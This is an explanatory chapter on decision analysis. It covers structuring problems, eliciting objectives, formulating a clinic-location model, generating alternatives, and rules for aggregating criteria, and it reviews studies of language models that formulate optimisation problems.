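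The proposal is conceptual, and the wedding is an invented example. Mazri and colleagues do not compare projects that designed participation early with projects that improvised. Their criteria also leave difficult judgements to the analyst. For example, one criterion, from the literature on public participation, is that stakeholders should be involved early, but Mazri and colleagues point out that those who proposed it do not explain how early is early enough.

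### Ends, means and forgotten objectives

Once the right people are taking part, the analyst has to find out what they want. An objective here is something a person hopes to achieve by deciding, such as "shorten patients' journeys". It is different from an objective function, which the analyst may write later, based on several objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, distinguish fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake in the situation at hand, from means objectives, which matter because they help to achieve something else. The same words can express either kind. "Increase my knowledge" is a means objective for a student who studies only to earn more, but a fundamental objective for one who enjoys knowing things.

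Confusing the two can change the answer. Suppose the health office gives two plans marks out of ten on each objective, and weights the objectives equally. Plan A gets 8 for ease of access and 4 for affordability, an average of 6. Plan B gets 5 and 8, an average of 6.5, and wins. Then somebody adds "put clinics near bus stops" as a third objective, on which A scores 8 and B scores 5. A's average rises to 6.7, B's falls to 6, and A wins. But bus stops matter only because they make clinics easier to reach, so the office has counted access twice.

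The analyst should leave bus stops out of the scoring but keep them in the discussion, because means objectives help people think of new alternatives, such as moving a bus stop. To identify means objectives, the analyst can ask why each objective is important. If the answer is another objective on the list, the first one is a means.

All this assumes that people can say what their objectives are. Bond and colleagues tested the assumption in three experiments with business students. Participants first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a particular decision, then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about thirty. Finally, they matched the ticked objectives with the ones they had written. The unmatched ones were objectives they had recognised as relevant but not thought of. The figures below are averages per participant.

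| Decision | Usable participants | Relevant objectives | Thought of unaided | Only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Business school (full-time students)** | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| **Business school (executive students)** | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| **Summer internship** | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students choosing an internship were facing that decision at the time. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through, and still missed about half of them.

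People often missed objectives that were important to them. The executive students ranked their ten most important objectives a week after the first session, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Thirty-five per cent had failed to write down the objective they now ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. On a scale from 1 to 9, the internship students gave an average rating of 7.4 to the objectives they had thought of themselves and 6.8 to those they had only recognised.

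To test whether people would approve anything reasonable on a list, Bond and colleagues added an objective that no participant had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings. Its average rating was only 2.9, so the students were not approving whatever they saw. This does not prove that they already held the recognised objectives before seeing the list, which, on the constructive view, may have helped to form some of them. Either way, an analyst who stops at the client's first answer will leave out much of what the client later cares about.

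Keeney found a similar pattern at Seagate, a maker of disc drives that was merging about a dozen acquired firms into a software company. He interviewed twelve executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and sent them their lists to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had mentioned 14 of them. The managers agreed as a group that the full list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the students' individual ticks, because an executive may accept a colleague's objective for the company without having forgotten it.

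In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), the same researchers looked for remedies. They asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship, and the students listed 6.4 on average. When asked to review the list and add anything missing, students added only 0.55 more on average. When also told that most people list fewer than half of their objectives at first, students added 2.8. When asked for at least nine more, they added 4.9. On average, students rated the additions as highly as their original objectives.

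Examples were less helpful. In another of the 2010 experiments, students who saw four sample objectives before starting later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. The samples seem to have fixed the first group's attention on one part of the problem. Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to list their objectives alone, try to double the number, and only then look at a template or talk to the group.

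Neither paper shows that people with longer lists make better choices, as Bond and colleagues acknowledge of the 2008 experiments. A forgotten objective makes no difference to the choice if every alternative does equally well on it, but the analyst cannot know that without learning what the objective is.

### Objectives from a language model

A language model can produce a list of objectives in seconds, so it is an obvious substitute for the master list. Jay Simon and Johannes Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), tested how good such lists are. They took six published studies in which decision analysts had worked out objectives for an organisation or public policy, on subjects such as evacuating large buildings and planning cybersecurity. For each study, they gave GPT-4o mini a one-sentence prompt and a detailed prompt that explained nine properties of a good set of objectives and told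 the model to leave out means objectives.

Simon and Siebert then scored the twelve lists on the nine properties, from 1 (strongly disagree that the list has the property) to 7 (strongly agree). At least one author of each original study reviewed the scores.

| Property | Median score |
|---|---|
| **Understandable**: clear, with little jargon | 6.25 |
| **Controllable**: the choice can affect each objective | 5 |
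| **Measurable**: each objective has a clear measure | 5 |
| **Operational**: the necessary information is obtainable | 5 |
| **Essential**: nothing unnecessary | 3 |
| **Nonredundant**: nothing counted twice | 3 |
| **Complete**: nothing important missing | 2.75 |
| **Decomposable**: each objective can be judged separately | 2.75 |
| **Concise**: similar objectives grouped together | 2 |

The model did well on properties of individual objectives but badly on most properties of the whole list. It usually produced twenty objectives, many of them means rather than ends. For the evacuation of buildings, it still overlooked the risk to rescuers and the effect on the friends and relatives of those inside. The detailed prompt hardly helped, improving 15 of 54 scores and worsening six.

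More guidance helped in the two settings where Simon and Siebert tried it. They gave the model techniques for thinking of objectives and then a critique of its first attempt. The lists shrank to six objectives and scored 5 for avoiding redundancy, up from 2 and 2.5. Completeness changed little, rising from 3 to 4 in one setting and falling from 5 to 4.5 in the other. Writing the critique also required an expert, so a health office without an analyst could not easily copy the method.

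Keeney, whose evacuation study was one of the six, judged both of the model's lists "better than most individuals could create" but unfit for evaluating alternatives. His praise is consistent with the student experiments, where people working alone missed about half of their objectives. Simon and Siebert recommend that people brainstorm before seeing the model's list, so that it does not anchor them, and that an analyst then merge the lists and remove the means objectives.

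These scores come from old models. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, as does Grok-2, one of three models that Simon and Siebert used to check their findings. The other two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Current models are far more capable and may do much better. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used a newer one, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, to turn plain descriptions of two planning problems into working models, including objectives, uncertainties and the perspectives of different stakeholders. The results were acceptable after a few rounds of human correction. But both problems were hypothetical, and one was a standard textbook case about lake pollution. Pei and colleagues did not score the objectives as Simon and Siebert had, so their results do not show whether newer models have the same weaknesses.

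Even a perfect general list would not complete the description of the problem situation. A model can suggest that cities often care about crowded districts, but someone has to ask the councillors whether they do and how much money they have.

### Who steers the conversation

A critic could say that structuring just moves the real decision to an earlier stage, where the analyst or the most forceful participant can settle it unnoticed. Ackermann and colleagues, who advocate these methods, accept that another analyst would draw a different map. In the experiment with sample objectives, four examples at the top of a page were enough to make people's own lists less complete.

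If people write their lists of objectives alone, a confident speaker cannot set the agenda. Bond and colleagues also suggest that group members take turns offering one objective at a time, and that a public agency show each stakeholder what became of their objectives in the combined list. The analyst can show a map to the person whose account it represents and correct it on the spot. An anonymous group map hides who proposed what, but a speaker's manner can still influence it, because Ackermann and colleagues advise analysts to recognise goals partly by emphasis and body language. Someone who speaks forcefully may therefore find more of their wishes at the top of the map.

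The client may also try to steer the process by using participation to approve a solution it has already chosen. Mazri and colleagues tell the analyst to deal with this openly and assess the risks, but they do not say when to refuse the work. None of these precautions can protect people who were not invited to take part.

Skipping the structuring would not remove the influence, though. The health office steered the clinic plan with the phrase "as few clinics as possible", and the analyst steered it further by accepting the phrase without asking why. If they had written down the participants, stakes and objectives, a councillor could have seen that the riverside districts were missing and objected before the analyst ran the program. For an important decision, the client could also pay a second analyst to map the same interviews independently. Any goal that appears on only one of the two maps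 is a reason to ask the interviewees about it.

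## Turning the situation into a formal problem

The health office has learned from the interviews, maps and lists of objectives what people want from the clinics. An algorithm cannot use this material yet because it lacks a set of alternatives and a way of dividing that set. Colorni and Tsoukiàs describe a sequence of steps for an analyst to turn the client's own words into input for an algorithm.

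### What only the client can supply

The chain starts with *ground information*, which is whatever the client says about the problem, usually in no particular order. The analyst uses *learning protocols*, which are questions and observations, to find the preferences in these statements and agree with the client on exactly what they compare. This yields the *primitives*, the essential information that only the client can supply. The analyst then uses *modelling tools* to express the primitives as functions, constraints or probabilities, which make up the *input*.

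In the clinic case, the ground information is the health office's wish to cover the city with few clinics. The analyst asks and learns that a district counts as covered if a neighbouring district has a clinic. The primitives are a yes-or-no decision for each district and preferences on two attributes, for more coverage and fewer clinics. The analyst then needs a table of which districts are neighbours and a formula that counts clinics. Because the office insists on full coverage, coverage becomes a constraint and the number of clinics becomes the objective function.

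A client may also compare attributes, as in "travel matters more than cost". Colorni and Tsoukiàs do not count such statements as primitives, because the analyst can infer importance from choices between alternatives. For example, a client who prefers a near, expensive site to a distant, cheap one values the shorter journey more than the saving. But the client might choose differently if the saving doubled, so the analyst needs several comparisons before saying much about importance in general.

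The primitives also limit which methods the analyst can use. If the client cannot say how likely various futures are, even by comparing simple bets, the analyst has to rule out methods that need probabilities. Colorni and Tsoukiàs therefore regard primitives as a commitment by the client, who "can be evanescent, but up to a certain limit." Without primitives, the analyst can offer no formal help.

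### Six districts in a ring

A smaller version of the clinic problem can be solved by hand. Six districts lie in a ring around a lake, numbered so that district 6 touches district 1. A clinic serves its own district and both neighbours. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if district *i* gets a clinic and 0 if it does not. Serving everyone with the fewest clinics then means

minimising *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ + *x*₆,

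subject to *x*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₊₁ ≥ 1 for every district *i*,

where the numbering runs on around the ring.

There are 2⁶ = 64 possible plans. Requiring service for district 1 removes the eight plans with no clinic in districts 6, 1 or 2, which leaves 56. Adding the same requirement for districts 2 to 6 in turn leaves 52, 48, 44, 41 and 39. Colorni and Tsoukiàs treat each requirement as a separate rating problem, which divides plans into acceptable and unacceptable. Finding which remaining plans have the fewest clinics is a ranking problem, so even this small exercise is a sequence of seven formal decision problems.

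One clinic serves three districts, so six districts need at least two clinics. Two are enough if they stand opposite each other, in districts 1 and 4, 2 and 5, or 3 and 6. These three plans are equally good under the model.

The analyst then asks what should happen if a clinic has to close. The office had not thought about it, but decides that every district must still have service. Each district now needs two clinics within reach, so the 1 on the right of the constraint becomes a 2. Each clinic serves only three districts, and six districts must each be served twice, so the town needs at least four clinics. Four are enough if the two districts without a clinic are opposite each other, as when the clinics are in districts 2, 3, 5 and 6.

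The next question is how many clinics the council can pay for, and the answer is one. Full coverage is then impossible, and the office has to say what it wants instead. It decides to reach as many residents as possible. The populations of districts 1 to 6, in thousands, are 30, 20, 10, 10, 10 and 40. The analyst adds a variable *y*ᵢ, which is 1 if district *i* has service, and maximises

30*y*₁ + 20*y*₂ + 10*y*₃ + 10*y*₄ + 10*y*₅ + 40*y*₆,

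subject to *y*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₊₁ for every district, and to no more than one clinic in total. A clinic in district 1 reaches 40 + 30 + 20 = 90 thousand of the 120 thousand residents. District 6 has the most people and may seem the obvious place, but a clinic there reaches only 80 thousand.

| Question to the client | Answer | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| **What must the plan achieve?** | Serve every district with as few clinics as possible | Two clinics, in 1 and 4, 2 and 5, or 3 and 6 |
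| **What if a clinic closes?** | Every district must still have service | Four clinics, leaving out two opposite districts |
| **How many clinics can you afford?** | One, reaching as many residents as possible | District 1, reaching 90,000 of 120,000 |

A computer can check all 64 plans in an instant, so a better algorithm would not have improved any of these answers. The plan changed each time because the analyst asked the client another question.

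Small misunderstandings can also change the answer. Colorni and Tsoukiàs write that a facility covers the "adjacent" districts. An analyst who took this literally, and forgot that a clinic also serves its own district, would get a minimum of four clinics instead of two for the original problem. The program would report four as the optimum without any warning.

### Where the alternatives come from

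For the ring, the analyst could list the alternatives once the districts were known. But clients often have only a vague idea of what they could do. Colorni and Tsoukiàs prove that constructing the set of alternatives is itself a decision problem by describing a procedure that builds the set in rounds.

In their starting example, a buyer needs a new car and knows only that her husband cares about the colour. The first set of alternatives is the set of colours, which she and the analyst divide into, say, acceptable and unacceptable ones. If she is not satisfied, they add another attribute, such as price, or another decision, such as whether to buy or lease, and divide the richer set that results. They repeat this until she is satisfied.

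The proof needs several assumptions. The client must be able to name at least one attribute that matters, which Colorni and Tsoukiàs treat as a condition for having a decision problem at all. They also assume the client can treat the values of that attribute as options. This works for the colour of a car, but a health office cannot simply choose "short waiting times", because somebody has to find an action that shortens them.

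Somebody also has to think of the next attribute or decision whenever the client is dissatisfied. Colorni and Tsoukiàs call this work creative, as opposed to the technical work of dividing the set, and suggest that formal theories of design might help with it. They set no limit on the number of rounds. The procedure ends when the client declares herself satisfied, but she might never do so, or might do so too soon if she has not heard of a better option.

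The proof shows that every round contains a formal decision problem, but not that solving such problems will generate good alternatives. The argument still helps an analyst locate the trouble when a client rejects one result after another. If the council dislikes every way of choosing among the clinic plans, the analyst should stop adjusting the method of choice and look for other plans. One such plan is a van that visits each district on a different day, which no combination of *x*₁ to *x*₆ represents.

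### Alice's missing option

Colorni and Tsoukiàs give an example of such a search. Alice is thinking of submitting a paper to a very selective conference that is expensive to reach. A flight is affordable now, but she would have to pay for it herself, and her department will refund her only if the conference accepts the paper. If she waits for the decision, the fare will rise and may exceed the department's budget, in which case she cannot go.

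She can submit and buy now, submit and wait, or not submit. Her ranking of these options depends on what happens.

| What happens | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted, and the later fare is within budget** | Buy now | Wait | Do not submit |
| **Accepted, but the later fare is too high** | Buy now | Do not submit | Wait |
| **Rejected** | Do not submit | Wait | Buy now |

Rejection is by far the most likely outcome, so a cautious Alice will not submit. Colorni and Tsoukiàs call this decision rational but "extremely frustrating", and take her frustration as a reason to look for other options.

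So far the only cost in the model is the price of the ticket. Separating the cost of booking a seat from the cost of the ticket itself gives a value to the time between booking and buying. Alice can then submit her paper, pay a small fee to hold today's fare, and buy the ticket only if the conference accepts the paper.

Suppose the ticket costs €400 now, the fee is €40 with no refund, and the chance of acceptance is 10%. Buying now would cost Alice an average of 0.9 × €400 = €360 of her own money, because she loses the fare if the conference rejects her. Holding the fare costs her €40. Waiting costs her nothing, but she might be accepted and be unable to go.

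If the conference rejects the paper, Colorni and Tsoukiàs subtract a loss for the missed reward when Alice has bought a ticket or waited, but not when she has held the fare. This makes holding the fare look better than it should, and they rank it second in all three situations. With the same loss in every case, it comes third if the paper is rejected, behind waiting, because Alice has also paid the fee to hold the fare. Holding the fare is still attractive, since it protects her against the higher fare for a tenth of the price of a ticket.

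Colorni and Tsoukiàs generalise this in *Designing alternatives in decision problems*, where new alternatives come from separating attributes that the client had lumped together. They also survey the literature and find that researchers have paid the subject little attention in fifty years. Alice learns where to look by separating attributes, but she still has to find an airline that will hold a fare.

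### New alternatives in public policy

A public policy can fail because of an alternative that nobody has modelled. In *Studying the generation of alternatives in public policy making processes*, Ferretti, Pluchinotta and Tsoukiàs (2019) reconstruct two Italian cases to find out what led to new alternatives.

The regional authority in Apulia wanted to protect its groundwater while keeping agriculture productive. A consortium charged farmers €0.12 per cubic metre of surface water for the first 2,050 cubic metres per hectare and €0.36 beyond that, up to 4,000. The higher price was meant to push farmers towards crops that need little irrigation, such as durum wheat. But most farmers had wells, considered the well water theirs, and counted only the cost of pumping it.

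Suppose a field of tomatoes needs 3,000 cubic metres of water per hectare and pumping costs €0.20 per cubic metre. The last 950 cubic metres would cost €342 from the consortium but €190 from the well, so the farmer keeps growing tomatoes and pumps that water from the well. When Ferretti and colleagues wrote the authority's problem as a mathematical programme, the programme had no variable for groundwater, which in effect assumes that farmers use none. The authority's restrictive plan of 2009 caused strong conflict, and the authority had not implemented it by the time of the study.

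Adding the missing variable made other policies conceivable. The region could map the wells, which nobody had done, and set up an agency to manage groundwater and charge for it. An analyst using the original model could not have compared these policies with the old one, because that model left out the wells.

The other case is about parking in Alberobello, a World Heritage town. The municipality had found five suitable sites and expected to build on one. Then it learned that it might get enough outside funding to build on up to three. This increased the alternatives from five sites to 25 combinations of one, two or three sites.

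The municipality's preferences changed as well. For a single car park, a site closer to the sights was better. With several, coaches could drop visitors near the centre, wait further out and collect them somewhere else, so a distant site became useful. An analyst who had added up the old scores of the individual sites would have missed this.

Ferretti and colleagues conclude that new alternatives arise when someone is dissatisfied with the existing ones or when a constraint changes. They also suggest scoring benefits and costs separately and combining them late, so that good alternatives are not overlooked because of the present budget. In the ring of six districts, this would mean telling the council that one clinic reaches 90,000 residents and two opposite clinics reach all 120,000. The council could then decide whether to look for more money to reach the last 30,000. Ferretti and colleagues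 warn against generalising from two cases that they analysed after the event.

Analysts can also set out to create alternatives without waiting for dissatisfaction. Tosunlu, Guillaume and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating problem structuring methods with formal design theory*, tried this in Limaoua, in southern Tunisia, where users draw about 47 million cubic metres a year from an aquifer that regains only 36 million. They interviewed farmers, officials and others, held three workshops, and combined the participants' cognitive maps into one. They turned this map into a tree of values and used the tree to build combinations that might suggest new policies. To avoid just rearranging familiar ideas, they brought in concepts the workshops had hardly discussed and asked why certain values were absent.

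The way people assemble a policy from a fixed list of measures can affect which ones they choose. Hämäläinen, Lahtinen and Virtanen (2024), in *Generating policy alternatives for decision making*, asked 429 people, mostly students, to choose eight out of fifteen measures against climate change. Everyone did the task twice, once by adding measures to an empty list and once by removing them from the full list. Only 35% chose the same eight both times, although the two selections usually differed by just one or two measures.

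Some of these people may have changed their minds between the rounds, so Hämäläinen and colleagues also compared the groups on the first round alone. Most measures were chosen about equally often under both procedures, but 63% of those who added measures included one to conserve energy in transport, compared with 48% of those who removed measures. With fifteen measures, one difference could arise by chance, but the p-value for this one was below 0.002, which stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by fifteen. Removing measures also took about 20% longer and felt harder. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest that starting with a full basket may encourage people to consider the policy as a whole, though the experiment did not test this. An analyst who has time could ask a group to work both ways and discuss any measure that appears in only one basket.

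### Solving the wrong problem

Language models can now turn a problem described in ordinary language into an objective function, constraints and working code. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys nearly 180 publications in this field and describes formulation as the step from a written problem to a mathematical model. Formulation in this sense does not include checking whether the written problem is the one the client has.

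*The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a production planner who reports the factory's normal capacity but forgets the overtime already scheduled. Suppose normal capacity is 100 orders, overtime adds 20, and customers have placed 115. The model will recommend sending 15 orders to an outside firm, although the factory could have filled them all. The model is valid and the program has solved it correctly, but the recommendation is wrong for this factory because the model omits the overtime.

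In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) use *premature formulation* to mean starting to build a model before the available information supports a meaningful one. They call a description complete if every plausible way of filling its gaps leads to the same formulation. A description of a delivery problem is incomplete if it omits whether couriers must return to the depot, because the answer changes the constraints. A system that assumes without asking that they must return makes what the paper calls a *silent assumption*.

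To measure how often this happens, they took complete descriptions of optimisation problems and removed about half of the facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions that a reader could not work out from the rest. This gave 100 cases with 178 hidden requirements, of which they classed 158 as core. A language model could question a simulated user, played by another program, until it said it was ready to build the optimisation model. The simulated user had the hidden facts but answered only what it was asked. In one version of the test, the language model offered three possible answers with each question, and the simulated user could correct them.

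| Model | Runs that recovered every core requirement | Questions per run | Silent assumptions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus-4.8** | 58.3% | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 50.6% | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 44.9% | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| **GLM-5.1** | 43.4% | 2.0 | 0.71 |

With open questions, the four models recovered every core requirement in 47% to 58% of runs, and Opus-4.8 again did best. All of them asked few questions and often stopped while something important was missing.

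Ge and colleagues then gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a procedure called InterOPT, which keeps a list of unresolved gaps and ties its questions to them. When the questions came with suggested answers, the model's success rate rose from 50.6% to 67.5%, but it asked about ten questions per run instead of 2.4. When the questions were open, the rate rose only from 47.2% to 53.8%, and an automated judge found that 203 of 500 runs had stopped too early. A simpler interview procedure, adapted from a system called ORPilot, achieved a higher rate on open questions, 58.3%, with about five per run. Asking more questions helps, but the models are poor at judging when they have asked enough.

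She and colleagues studied descriptions that contain mistakes as well as omissions. They had a language model rewrite standard practice problems as an uncertain or forgetful person might, adding errors such as a wrong budget introduced by "approximately". In 323 of the 414 test descriptions, at least one error could not be corrected from the description alone, because the text was compatible with more than one correction.

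The researchers compared ordinary prompting with their system, AMAO, which looks for errors before modelling begins. For some versions, they also trained the underlying model on similar descriptions. In the table, the repair rate is the share of individual errors repaired, and the solution rate is the share of descriptions for which the program found the correct optimal value.

| System | Errors repaired, answer in the text | Errors repaired, answer missing | Solved, sufficient text | Solved, insufficient text |
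|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash, step-by-step prompt** | 46.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 31.9% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash with AMAO** | 74.7% | 61.1% | 75.5% | 36.5% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6 with AMAO** | 77.5% | 62.1% | 72.9% | 29.9% |
| **Qwen3-32B, trained, with AMAO** | 94.0% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 53.4% |

AMAO helped most where the text contained the answer. The high repair rates for missing answers are surprising because, by definition, the text did not determine those answers. A guess can match the original by chance, and the trained model may have guessed better because it was trained on errors produced in the same way, but a manager could not rely on either.

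Some failures had causes other than the descriptions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with AMAO solved 89%, 84% and 58% of the original, error-free problems that She and colleagues had drawn from the three collections.

To handle cases that need more information, they added a step in which GPT-5.5 decides whether to question the user. It correctly asked for clarification on 286 of the 323 insufficient descriptions, and asked unnecessarily on 34 of the 91 sufficient ones. Clarification raised the share of correct solutions from 47.1% to 73.2%. They estimated this improvement by combining recorded results from the separate steps rather than measuring it in one continuous run, and assumed that unnecessary questions would leave the solution unchanged.

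Adding the missing fact may also leave other parts of the description wrong. When She and colleagues removed the instruction to preserve the correct parts of a description, the system still recovered and used 99.4% of the missing facts, but only 84% of the final descriptions were entirely right. An analyst who corrects a budget should therefore reread the other constraints too.

The users in both studies were simulated, and stronger models have come out since. A real client may volunteer a fact that nobody asked for, which would make the task easier. But a real client may also never have considered a question that a simulated user can usually answer from a file. The health office had no view on what should happen when a clinic closed until the analyst raised it. The recovery rates therefore measure how well a system finds requirements that already exist, and are weak evidence of how well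 it would help a client form new ones.

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four language models 30 business scenarios and had human experts resolve the ambiguities the models detected. The models' advice improved, above all in keeping to the stated constraints. Ozturk Birim and colleagues also gave the models instructions based on flawed assumptions, which some models challenged and others followed.

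## Combining several values, opinions and scenarios

Suppose the city council has found more money and is comparing several complete clinic plans. Three councillors judge each plan on its cost and on patients' travel time, and each judgement depends on whether the population grows or stays the same. Each plan therefore receives twelve judgements, and one plan will seldom be best on all twelve. An optimisation procedure works on preferences along a single attribute, so somebody first has to combine the twelve judgements into one.

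Colorni and Tsoukiàs treat values, opinions and scenarios alike at this stage. Wherever the separate preferences come from, the technical task is to combine them into a single preference over the alternatives, which is called aggregation.

A program can discard dominated plans without knowing how the council weighs cost against travel. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. According to Słowiński (2018), in *Basic notions of Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding/Making*, dominance is the only objective information that several dimensions provide. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025) contrasts such techniques, which return a set of good compromises, with the classical practice of reducing several objectives to one. The council must still choose from that set, because it can build only one plan.

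### What an evaluation model contains

The evaluation model is where the aggregation happens. Tsoukiàs gives it six parts:

- The *alternatives*, here the clinic plans.
- The *attributes* that describe them, such as travel time and building cost.
- A *scale* for each attribute, which may be minutes, euros, or words such as "poor", "fair" and "good".
- The *criteria*, which add the client's preferences to the attributes. Travel time is an attribute, whereas "shorter is better, but a minute makes no difference" is a criterion.
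- The *treatment of uncertainty*, such as two population forecasts and the client's view of how likely each is.
- The *rules of combination*, which turn everything above into an overall comparison.

Tsoukiàs warns that the choice of scale or rule can change the answer even when the client has stated the problem clearly.

### Three rules and three winners

Ana, Ben and Cleo score three plans out of ten.

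| Plan | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average | Worst score | Majority prefers it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6.7 | 2 | Y |
| **Y** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | neither |
| **Z** | 4 | 9 | 6 | 6.3 | 4 | X and Y |

No plan dominates another. X has the highest average score, Y has the best worst score, and Z wins by pairwise majority because Ben and Cleo prefer it to both X and Y. All three calculations are correct, but they combine the opinions differently. Averaging lets Ana's enthusiasm make up for Cleo's dislike, the worst-score rule protects whoever is least satisfied, and majority voting counts how many people prefer a plan, regardless of how strongly.

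The rules also need different information. Suppose Ana scores generously, and her scores should be halved to be comparable with other people's. The averages become 5.0 for X, 4.2 for Y and 5.7 for Z, so Z overtakes X. The majority result does not change because Ana still ranks the plans in the same order.

The three columns could also be one person's scores under three equally likely futures. The average is then an expected value, and the worst-score rule is a form of caution. Averaging is easier to defend here than across people, because one person can accept a loss in one future for a gain in another, whereas Cleo gets nothing from Ana's 10. The technical task may be the same for people and scenarios, as Colorni and Tsoukiàs hold, but a rule that suits one may be hard to justify for the other.

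### Five checks before aggregation

Colorni and Tsoukiàs list five matters for the analyst to settle before aggregating anything. The answers rule out some methods and permit others.

The analyst first asks whether the client can compare *differences* of preference on an attribute or can only put the alternatives in order. An average is meaningful only if the client can compare differences. Słowiński repeats Roy's warning that attaching numbers to the levels of a qualitative scale does not make it quantitative. Suppose one panel of residents rates site A "good" and another rates it "poor", while both rate site B "fair". If the analyst codes poor, fair and good as 1, 2 and 3, the sites have the same average. Site A wins with 1, 2 and 4, and site B wins with 1, 3 and 4, although all three codings keep the ratings in the same order. If the client can supply only an order, the analyst should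 replace sums and averages with methods that use only order, such as majority comparisons or "if ..., then ..." rules.

The next consideration is *commensurability*, which means that the client can compare a difference on one attribute with a difference on another. For example, the analyst might ask whether cutting a journey from 30 minutes to 20 is worth more than saving €200,000. The client's answers to such questions give the analyst trade-offs, which put all the attributes on one scale and make aggregation easy. Without those answers, the analyst cannot use a weighted sum, even if time and money are each measured properly.

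The third check concerns *preferential independence*. If someone wants red wine with meat and white with fish, the analyst can't record their preference about wine separately from the food. In a numerical example from Słowiński, a buyer choosing between two expensive cars prefers the comfortable one that uses more fuel. Between two cheap cars with the same comfort and fuel figures as the expensive pair, the buyer prefers the economical one. No sum of separate values for price, comfort and fuel can reproduce these preferences. The price is equal within each pair and cancels out, so the sum has to favour the same combination of comfort and fuel both times.

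Criteria that depend on one another can still be combined, but with a more complicated formula, such as the Choquet integral, which gives weights to groups of criteria as well as to single ones. In Słowiński's example, the head of a science school cares most about mathematics and physics, but pupils good at one are usually good at the other, and the head does not want to reward the same talent twice. The head therefore gives mathematics and physics weights of 0.45 each but only 0.5 together, and gives all three subjects, including literature, a weight of 1. For a pupil with 18 in mathematics, 18 in physics and 10 in literature, the first 10 marks, reached in every subject, count in full. The other 8, reached only in mathematics and physics, count half, so the score is 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14. A pupil with 15 in every subject scores 15 and comes first. A weighted average with weights of 3, 3 and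 2 would have put the first pupil ahead, by 16 to 15. The Choquet integral requires all the subjects to share one scale on which differences are meaningful, so the first two checks still apply.

The analyst must also find out whether the client has explicit *reasons against* an alternative, rather than just no reasons for it. If the council will never put a clinic on a flood plain, a plain weighted sum will misrepresent its preferences, because the sum lets savings compensate for flood risk. The analyst can exclude such sites beforehand or use a method that allows vetoes.

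Finally, client and analyst have to agree on the *properties* that the method and its result must have. They may want a method that they can explain to the public, one that treats all participants alike, or one that nobody can manipulate. These requirements can rule out a method that passes every other check. For example, voters can manipulate the Borda count, in which they rank the candidates and each place earns points. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was intended for honest people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives an election with four candidates and three voters, in which places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter dishonestly moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins.

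The checks can rule out some methods, but more than one may remain. If Ana, Ben and Cleo's scores share a scale, all three rules that gave different results for X, Y and Z can still be used.

### Adding up values

The additive value model is the usual choice when the client can supply trade-offs and the preferences are independent. It gives alternative *a* the total

*V*(*a*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*a*) + ... + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*a*),

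where *vᵢ* measures how good *a* is on attribute *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight of that attribute.

Weights are easy to misunderstand. Suppose plan S has an average journey time of 15 minutes and costs €2.1 million, while plan T takes 35 minutes and costs €2.0 million. On each criterion, the better plan gets 100 points and the worse gets 0. The health office says cost matters most and gives it a weight of 0.7, so T wins by 70 to 30. But the office was thinking of cost in general, and the plans differ by only €100,000. The UK Government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends swing weighting, which takes account of how much the best and worst options differ on each criterion. The analyst would ask whether the office would rather save 20 minutes per journey or €100,000. If it prefers the 20 minutes, journey time gets the larger weight and S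 wins.

The best argument for the additive model is that it makes the client say how much of one thing to give up for another, and applies that answer to every plan. Anyone can trace a plan's total back to its parts and dispute a particular number. Ranking plans by their totals never produces cycles, and adding a plan cannot reverse the order of two others as long as the analyst keeps the scales and weights fixed. The total can also serve as an objective function, so the model works whether there are three possible plans or a million.

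Critics object that a value function cannot express some judgements. Słowiński points out that it allows only preference and indifference, and that indifference must be transitive. If patients are indifferent to each extra minute of travel, transitivity implies that they are also indifferent to an extra hour. Nor can a value function represent a client who finds two plans too different to compare, because it gives each plan a total, which implies that one is better or that they are equally good.

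### Asking whether one alternative outranks another

Outranking methods, which go back to Roy's work in the 1960s, compare alternatives in pairs. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) explains that in the ELECTRE family, *a* outranks *b* if the criteria on which *a* is at least as good as *b* carry enough of the total weight. In versions with a veto, *a* must also not be worse than *b* on any criterion by more than a set threshold.

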